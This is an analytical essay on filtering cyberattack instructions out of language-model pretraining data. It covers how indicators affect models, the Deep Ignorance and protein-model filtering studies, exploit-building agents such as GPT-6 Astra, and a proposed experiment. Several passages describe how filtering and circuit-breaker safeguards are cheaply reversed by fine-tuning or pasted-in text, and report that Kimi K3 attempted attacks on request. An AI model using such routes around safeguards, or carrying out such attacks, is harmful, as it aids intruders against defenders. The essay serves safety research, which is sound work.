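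CERT Polska found that the script that spread DynoWiper through the heating plant's network was very simple, with few distinguishing features apart from a policy name, a scheduled task name and an identifier. Defenders can search for those three strings, but an attacker repeating the method could use any names and would need the steps that CERT Polska describes elsewhere in the report.

A string is useful for detection if harmless activity rarely produces it, and actionable if it saves an attacker some work. File fingerprints, server addresses, invented names and typing errors are useful for detection but not actionable, while a command that changes a common Windows setting may be actionable but not useful for detection. The defenders' objection is strongest for strings that are both, such as the distinctive part of a malicious request that exploits a flaw.

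Many defenders will still have the rules whatever a filter does. Sigma is a common format that lets engineers write a rule once and translate it for different security products. Fortinet's *FortiSIEM Rules* includes a rule for shadow copy deletion that the company adapted from the public Sigma collection and switches on by default. ManageEngine's rule has the same title as the Sigma original. In companies with such products, the software matches activity against the rules, and a language model is more likely to be used to explain the alarm. Explaining it requires information about why attackers delete shadow copies and what they tend to do next, and most of that information is in levels 1 and 2.

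### The CyBERTuned experiments

Removing exact strings could also make a model worse at understanding the sentences around them. Jang, Cui and colleagues tested this in *Ignore Me But Don't Replace Me* (2024) for seven kinds of string, which they call non-linguistic elements, that they could find automatically: web addresses, email addresses, network addresses, two types of file fingerprint, Bitcoin addresses and CVE numbers. They left out code blocks and file paths, which are harder to extract, so their counts don't show how often security text contains commands.

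Security writing does contain an unusual number of such strings. Jang and colleagues found about 27,500 per million words in articles from 30 websites for expert readers, compared with about 460 in a sample of C4, the cleaned web collection. A rule that treated strings like these as noise would rarely change ordinary web text but would constantly change expert security reports.

The researchers started with RoBERTa, a small language model that learns by filling in hidden words, and trained copies of it further on 34,000 security articles. One copy was trained in the ordinary way. For another, they replaced every string, such as a web address, with a placeholder giving its type. Their preferred method left the text intact and never required the model to predict hidden parts of fingerprints, network addresses and similar codes, though the model still had to predict parts of web and email addresses.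 The model also learned to identify which type of string each token belonged to.

They then masked 77,983 security terms in other text and counted how many each model could restore. About 4,900 of them were within 20 tokens of a fingerprint, network address, Bitcoin address or CVE number.

| Further training | Score for finding names in malware reports (F1) | Terms restored | Terms restored near codes |
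|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.637 | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Ordinary | 0.648 | 38.2% | 46.0% |
| Strings replaced by placeholders | 0.664 | 38.1% | 43.8% |
| Strings kept, codes not predicted | 0.667 | 38.3% | 46.4% |

Placeholders did not hurt performance overall, and they improved it after further training for a specific task. The placeholder model did worse on terms close to the codes, restoring about 108 fewer than the ordinary model. This difference is small, and the paper reports no significance test for it. A plausible reason is that the test contained real fingerprints but the placeholder model's security training did not.

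The preferred method is close to the loss masking that Rathi and Radford tested. Jang and colleagues used it on a larger collection to train CyBERTuned, which came first or second among five models on all six security tasks they tried. Its training text may explain some of that lead, since the other models were trained on different collections.

The experiments are modest evidence that a hazard filter should leave indicators in place. Indicators contribute little to an attack, and removing them may slightly weaken a model's understanding of the surrounding report. Replacing commands might weaken that understanding more than replacing fingerprints did, because the words in a command have meanings that connect to the sentences around it, whereas a fingerprint is close to random and a model can learn almost nothing from predicting it.

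RoBERTa is also tiny by current standards and doesn't write answers to questions. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison using commands or the kind of model security teams now use, so a developer would have to run that experiment before relying on the result.

### Supplying exact strings when an analyst needs them

A developer could instead leave exact strings out of the training data and let the model look them up. The DFIR Report already presents some of its material in a way that would suit this. Its ActiveMQ report lists 30 network detection rules and many Sigma rules by number and title, and it directs readers to two sites for searching the Sigma rules. A model trained on that list would learn that a rule exists for, say, the silent installation of a remote-control program, and could fetch the current text when an analyst asked for it.

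Apart from safety, looking strings up has an advantage for defenders because many indicators go out of date. CERT Polska gives the month in which it observed each network address and marks several as servers the attackers had hijacked. A model that memorised those addresses in early 2026 might still label them hostile after the servers' owners had cleaned them up. Defenders most urgently need help with new attacks, and the exact strings for those have to come from fresh reports because the attacks happened after the model was trained.

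Filtering a report out of a model's training data also leaves the original on the web for people to read. Splunk's *Activemq Exploit Lockbit Ransomware* is a set of Windows logs from April 2026. The security company made them by re-enacting the ActiveMQ attack in a laboratory about two months after The DFIR Report published its account. Engineers can use such logs to check whether their detection rules would have caught the attacker. If the report had given only the purpose of each step, Splunk would have had to choose its own commands, and engineers would have been testing their rules against Splunk's guesses. Filtering would not have had this effect, because Splunk's staff could still have worked from the published report. They presumably filled in whatever the report left out, so the re-enactment doesn't show that the whole report belongs at level 4.

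The safety a lookup adds depends on who controls it. A company that runs its own model can record each request and check the analyst's identity before returning an exploit. With an open-weight model, anyone can connect a search tool to the same public rule collections. The filter would then only prevent the model from producing the strings from memory, which would barely hinder an attacker who can use a search engine.

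Lookups can also fail when an analyst doesn't know what to search for. In the ActiveMQ case, the attacker ran a scrambled PowerShell command on several machines. The analysts had to strip out characters, make two substitutions, decode the result and decompress it before they could read the code. A search for the scrambled text would probably have found nothing. A model could unscramble it with ordinary programming knowledge, but a model trained on few examples of such code might not recognise that it loads a hidden program into memory.

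The delay could matter in that case. The DFIR Report calculates that a company which noticed the attacker only on the second visit would have had less than 90 minutes before the ransomware ran. Fetching a rule takes seconds, but an hour spent working out what to look up would use up most of that time. A developer could test this approach by giving one group of analysts a filtered model with a rule library and another group an unfiltered model without one, then timing both on the same logs, including some scrambled commands that no public rule matches.

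## Whether a model can rebuild the instructions from the text that is kept

A filter that keeps incident accounts and removes working programs makes a model safer only if three premises are true:

1. The danger lies mainly in the instructions, not in accounts of what attackers did.
2. A model that never trained on the instructions lacks the ability to carry out the attacks.
3. The accounts that stay in the training data don't let the model work the instructions out for itself.

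Nobody has run the full experiment on cybersecurity text, which would mean removing the instructions and checking whether a model can rebuild them from the text that is kept. The best evidence that removing text can remove an ability comes from biology. AI systems that build exploits from public descriptions of software flaws are the best evidence that models can fill in missing instructions.

### Where the danger lies

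For human readers, most of the danger seems to come from the instructions. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, security researchers reproduced a vulnerability about three times as often when the report included code. An AI model can also learn from the huge amounts of ordinary source code in its pretraining data, and developers may later train it on exercises that reward success. Claude Opus 5's cyber skills rose even though Anthropic left cyber exercises out of its training.

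A model can also help an attacker who already has the necessary information. O'Brien has found that AI agents give "tremendous uplift" even to someone who already knows how to code. O'Brien therefore now considers it a mistake to have thought, when writing *Deep Ignorance* in 2025, that a model with a search tool added little, since its user could run the same searches. A criminal who has a complete ransomware program might want an agent to adapt it and run it against one company after another. Removing ransomware code from the training data would do little to prevent that, because the criminal can give the agent the code.

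### Removing a subject from the training data

*Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough public test of whether a model can be kept from learning something dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues tested for "biothreat proxy knowledge," facts related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves, using the biology part of the WMDP test.

To build the keyword list, the researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. The rest could go to ModernBERT, a small classifier they had trained on 198,184 labeled documents. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the compute used to train the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100s.

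They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For the first 500 billion, the data for both of the main filtered models went through the keyword list alone, which removed 8.4% of the documents. For the last 50 billion, they also ran one model's data through the classifier to put back documents the keywords had wrongly caught. The experiment therefore tested a blunt filter that selected documents by topic.

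Many WMDP questions are easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models scored about at chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

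### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues next tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, or further training, the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject, over as many as 10,000 steps. The models improved but, by O'Brien's account, stayed well below the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times as quickly. One of them, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. It soon failed even when the researchers fine-tuned on harmless Wikipedia text.

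Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the cost of one full fine-tuning run at about $50 and conclude that someone could reverse the filtering for under $100. That slightly overstates the attacker's success, because the run they priced didn't fully restore the model. Recovery was complete in their own experiment, in which they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences, then fine-tuned the models on those proteins. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, regained its lost performance for $47 to $79.

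Both attacks require the right text. O'Brien and colleagues expect this to be the main obstacle in biology, where the WMDP tests and datasets alone cost over $200,000 to make. It would be a much smaller obstacle for cyber text, because vulnerability reports and hacking tutorials are easy to collect in bulk. If one attacker fine-tuned a model on this material and shared it, others would not need to repeat the work.

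An attacker may not need fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the abstracts, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning and abstracts together. A cyber model would presumably behave the same way, so a user could paste in the Medusa advisory's appendix of commands, or an agent could find a tutorial with a search tool.

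Answering a question from an abstract mostly means finding the right sentence, though, so the result shows only that filtered models can use hazardous details somebody gives them. The ability that matters for the narrative text a filter would keep is working out details that nobody has given them.

### Why cyber skill may be harder to remove

A typical WMDP question asks what researchers observed in a particular virus experiment. A model that hasn't read about the experiment can't work out the answer by reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on this kind of knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents.

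Writing an exploit relies much less on facts like these. The programmer reads the code, works out how it will handle input its designers didn't expect, and tests the idea. This takes knowledge of programming languages, memory and operating systems, which comes from manuals and ordinary code that no developer would want to remove. An agent that gets an option wrong also sees an error message immediately and can try again a second later, while a biologist might wait days to learn that an experiment failed.

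A commenter on O'Brien's discussion thread made this objection more generally, arguing that a model that has never read about bombs might still work out how to build one from physics and chemistry, and that preventing this would mean weakening its general knowledge or its reasoning. The objection is probably strongest for software. But some cyber knowledge, such as the default password on an industrial controller, is as arbitrary as an experimental result, and a filter could work well on it.

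*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) provides a little direct evidence on cyber text. It compares models trained with and without research papers on cybersecurity and other subjects, and measures the effect of filtering as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.3 means the filtered model predicts the papers only as well as the unfiltered one did after 30% of its training. Across models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size on the removed subjects and stayed small on the rest.

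Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in protein models, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found it in medicine. The trend is encouraging for filtering, but none of these models was large enough to reason at length, run code and learn from its errors, which is how a model would rebuild missing instructions. The trend could stop or reverse in models that can do these things. How well a model predicts the next word of a security paper is also a poor measure of how well it can break into a computer.

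The closest thing to a practical test comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed "cyber-related data" from the training text and practice exercises for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, but kept general coding skills. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says the model scored 81% on an internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions, and was still better at attacks than its predecessor.

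A loss of 9.5 points is small for a filter that apparently removed the whole topic, but filtering from the start might have caused a larger loss. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as a further-trained successor to Kimi K3, built on the same base. If so, K3.1 Pro probably inherited whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about attacks.

### Exploits for flaws that nobody had described

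GPT-6 Astra is the strongest evidence that a model can attack software without instructions for the particular flaw. OpenAI first tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model gets the vulnerable source code, a short description and the fix, but no working example. Astra got a perfect score, even at its lowest reasoning setting.

Some of that score may have come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to attack the browser engine. This supports filtering, since removing write-ups of the older flaw might have prevented the success.

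OpenAI therefore made a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the program far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another OpenAI test, Astra solved 10 of 22 challenges and Sol solved 1. All but one of the flaws in that test were previously unknown.

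OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. Astra could search the web in these tests, so it may have looked up general methods.

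*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports Irregular's results on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and devices, with no planted flaws and no set route to the goal. Irregular tested Astra without internet access. Astra solved 86 of the challenges and Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
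| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Several of the 86 successes involved new discoveries, including a flaw in a widely used database system that let Astra run its own code on the server. Not all did, because a model could solve some challenges by exploiting a known flaw. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Nobody could have published instructions for flaws that nobody knew about, so Astra must have worked those attacks out. But OpenAI doesn't report removing attack text from the training data, which probably included many exploits for other flaws and tutorials on the standard ways to turn a programming error into control of a machine. An actionability filter would remove much of that text. Astra's results show that a strong model can apply general methods to a new flaw, but not whether it would have learned those methods from narrative text and ordinary code alone.

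### From public descriptions to working attacks

Descriptions of known flaws are closer to the text that an actionability filter would keep. *FORGE* (2026) summarises an early result in which agents using GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 publicly known flaws when they had the descriptions. CVE-GENIE, the system in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, succeeded on about half of the flaws it tried. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026) reports that another system, PoCGen, succeeded on 77% of flaws in JavaScript packages.

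These systems usually have much more than a description. CVE-GENIE also collects the vulnerable source code, the change that fixed it and any security advisories, some of which include a working example. A programmer can tell from the fix alone where the flaw was. So for open-source software, much of what an attacker needs is in ordinary code files that a filter would have no reason to remove.

CVE-GENIE's failures are weak evidence about the limits of reconstruction. *FORGE* counts 110 failures to set up the software, 198 runs that hit a time or cost limit, and 52 other technical errors, which together make up most of the failures. The system may have been unable to complete some of the runs that hit a limit, but others might have succeeded with more time or money.

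*LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) compared 20 agents and tested the best three on 80 real flaws in web software, with less favourable results. The three agents handled flaws in simple libraries well, but consistently failed when the target had several connected parts and required a login. They also did badly when information was incomplete, as it is by design in a narrative account.

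That result is from October 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a test of long, multi-stage attacks, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. By September 2026, Irregular found that Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average.

There is less evidence on intrusion reports. The adversary emulation system mentioned earlier turns threat reports into commands that run, but its language model presumably saw many such commands in training. Nobody can tell from the output which details the model inferred from the report and which it memorized in training. The same is true of every system in this section that rebuilt an exploit, since none is known to use a model trained without instructional text.

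How easily a model could rebuild a missing passage probably depends on the rest of its training data. The ratings below are rough judgments, not measurements.

| Text the filter removes | What the model could rebuild it from | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| A command for a built-in Windows tool | Microsoft's manuals | Very high |
| A simple program that encrypts files | Ordinary programming | High |
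| An exploit for open-source software | The source code and the fix | Fairly high for the strongest models |
| An exploit for a device with secret software | A general account of the attack | Low without access to the device |
| A default password | Nothing | Very low |

Many of the level 4 passages in ATT&CK and intrusion reports belong in the first row. The narrative text hardly matters for these passages, because a model could rebuild the instructions from the manuals alone.

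### Who a filter would still slow down

The case for filtering is stronger for weaker models than for Astra. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and didn't take full control of the program in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. A model that can't finish an exploit by itself may depend more on exploits it remembers.

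Kimi K3 also attempted attacks when the testers asked, so its safeguards gave little protection. Users of an open-weight model can easily remove its refusals, while undoing filtering takes some data and effort. Filtering's advantage may not last long. Irregular found Kimi K3 considerably more reliable in long attacks than the open-weight models it had tested before.

Filtering is also useful because it makes exact details harder for a model to get right. A model that has seen a command hundreds of times will usually reproduce it correctly, but one that has to piece it together will sometimes choose the wrong option. An agent can try again in a laboratory, but on a company's network every failed attempt leaves a record and may set off an alarm, so a model that needs five attempts is less useful to an intruder than one that needs one.

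A cyber filter would probably add the most effort for unskilled users. An expert can correct a faulty command or find a good tutorial to paste into the prompt, but a beginner may not know what went wrong. Fine-tuning also takes skill, and Maiwald and colleagues point out that some attackers may not be able to do it. Nobody has measured how much effort a filter would add for unskilled users, and it would add little once somebody had shared a fine-tuned copy of the model.

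O'Brien has become more cautious, writing in autumn 2026 that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe and that *Deep Ignorance* may have given too optimistic a picture. In O'Brien's view, the robust solution would also keep a model from reasoning about dangerous material in its prompt, but nobody yet knows how to build that. Such a model would clearly be less useful to cybersecurity defenders, who need help with the dangerous material they paste in.

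### An experiment with three models

A developer could settle much of this by training three models from scratch: one on unfiltered text, one on text with everything about cyberattacks removed, and one on text with only the attack instructions (levels 3 and 4 on the actionability scale) removed. The models would have the same design and number of training tokens, with ordinary text replacing whatever the filters removed. All three would then get the same training in coding and following requests, but no training to refuse, since a refusal could look like a lack of ability.

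Let U, T and A be the shares of attack tasks that the unfiltered, topic-filtered and actionability-filtered models complete. The share of the ability from cyber text that survives when only the narrative stays is

R = (A − T) / (U − T)

Suppose the unfiltered model completes 40% of the tasks (U) and the topic-filtered one 10% (T). If the actionability-filtered model completes 15%, R is about 0.17, so the narrative text restores little of the lost ability. If it completes 35%, R is about 0.83, and removing the instructions has achieved almost nothing. When U and T are nearly equal, R is meaningless, but the small gap means the model learned to attack from ordinary code.

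The attack tasks should use isolated machines and flaws that became public after the training data ended. Each model would try every task once with no help, once with a narrative account of a similar attack, and once with full instructions. If the actionability-filtered model fails with the narrative account but succeeds with the instructions, it lacks information that it can't work out. Testers should record the number of attempts and the cost as well as the successes, since a filter might slow attackers down without stopping them.

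The defensive tasks could include writing detection rules from logs, matching incidents to ATT&CK techniques, repairing vulnerable code and deobfuscating a malicious script. If the actionability filter is worth using, the model trained with it should score close to the unfiltered model on these tasks and clearly above the topic-filtered one. An ordinary programming test would show whether either filter had also reduced general programming ability.

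Imperfect filtering could spoil the comparison. If the filter misses a fifth of the instructional text, as in the earlier million-document example, the model may reproduce memorized instructions rather than rebuild them. The developer could search the kept text for the exact commands and code used in each attack task, and analyse the tasks with no matches separately.

With 200 tasks, a measured difference between 40% and 30% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so a modest effect would be barely detectable. Giving all the models the same tasks would narrow the margin somewhat.

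Nobody has published such an experiment, probably mainly because models large enough to complete real attacks are expensive to train. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, which comes to 2.3 × 10²² operations for each of the *Deep Ignorance* models. A model with 30 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens, which might manage simple attacks, would need about 47 times as much. At the chip prices and speeds that Maiwald and colleagues assume, training would cost around $3.6 million a model, or $11 million for all three, before any testing.

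A developer with more money could give copies of the three models the same cyber exercises and test them again. If the gap in their scores closed, the exercises would have made up for the missing text, and a developer who filtered the pretraining data would have to leave out the exercises as well. Fine-tuning other copies on public hacking tutorials would show how hard it is for an attacker to undo each filter.
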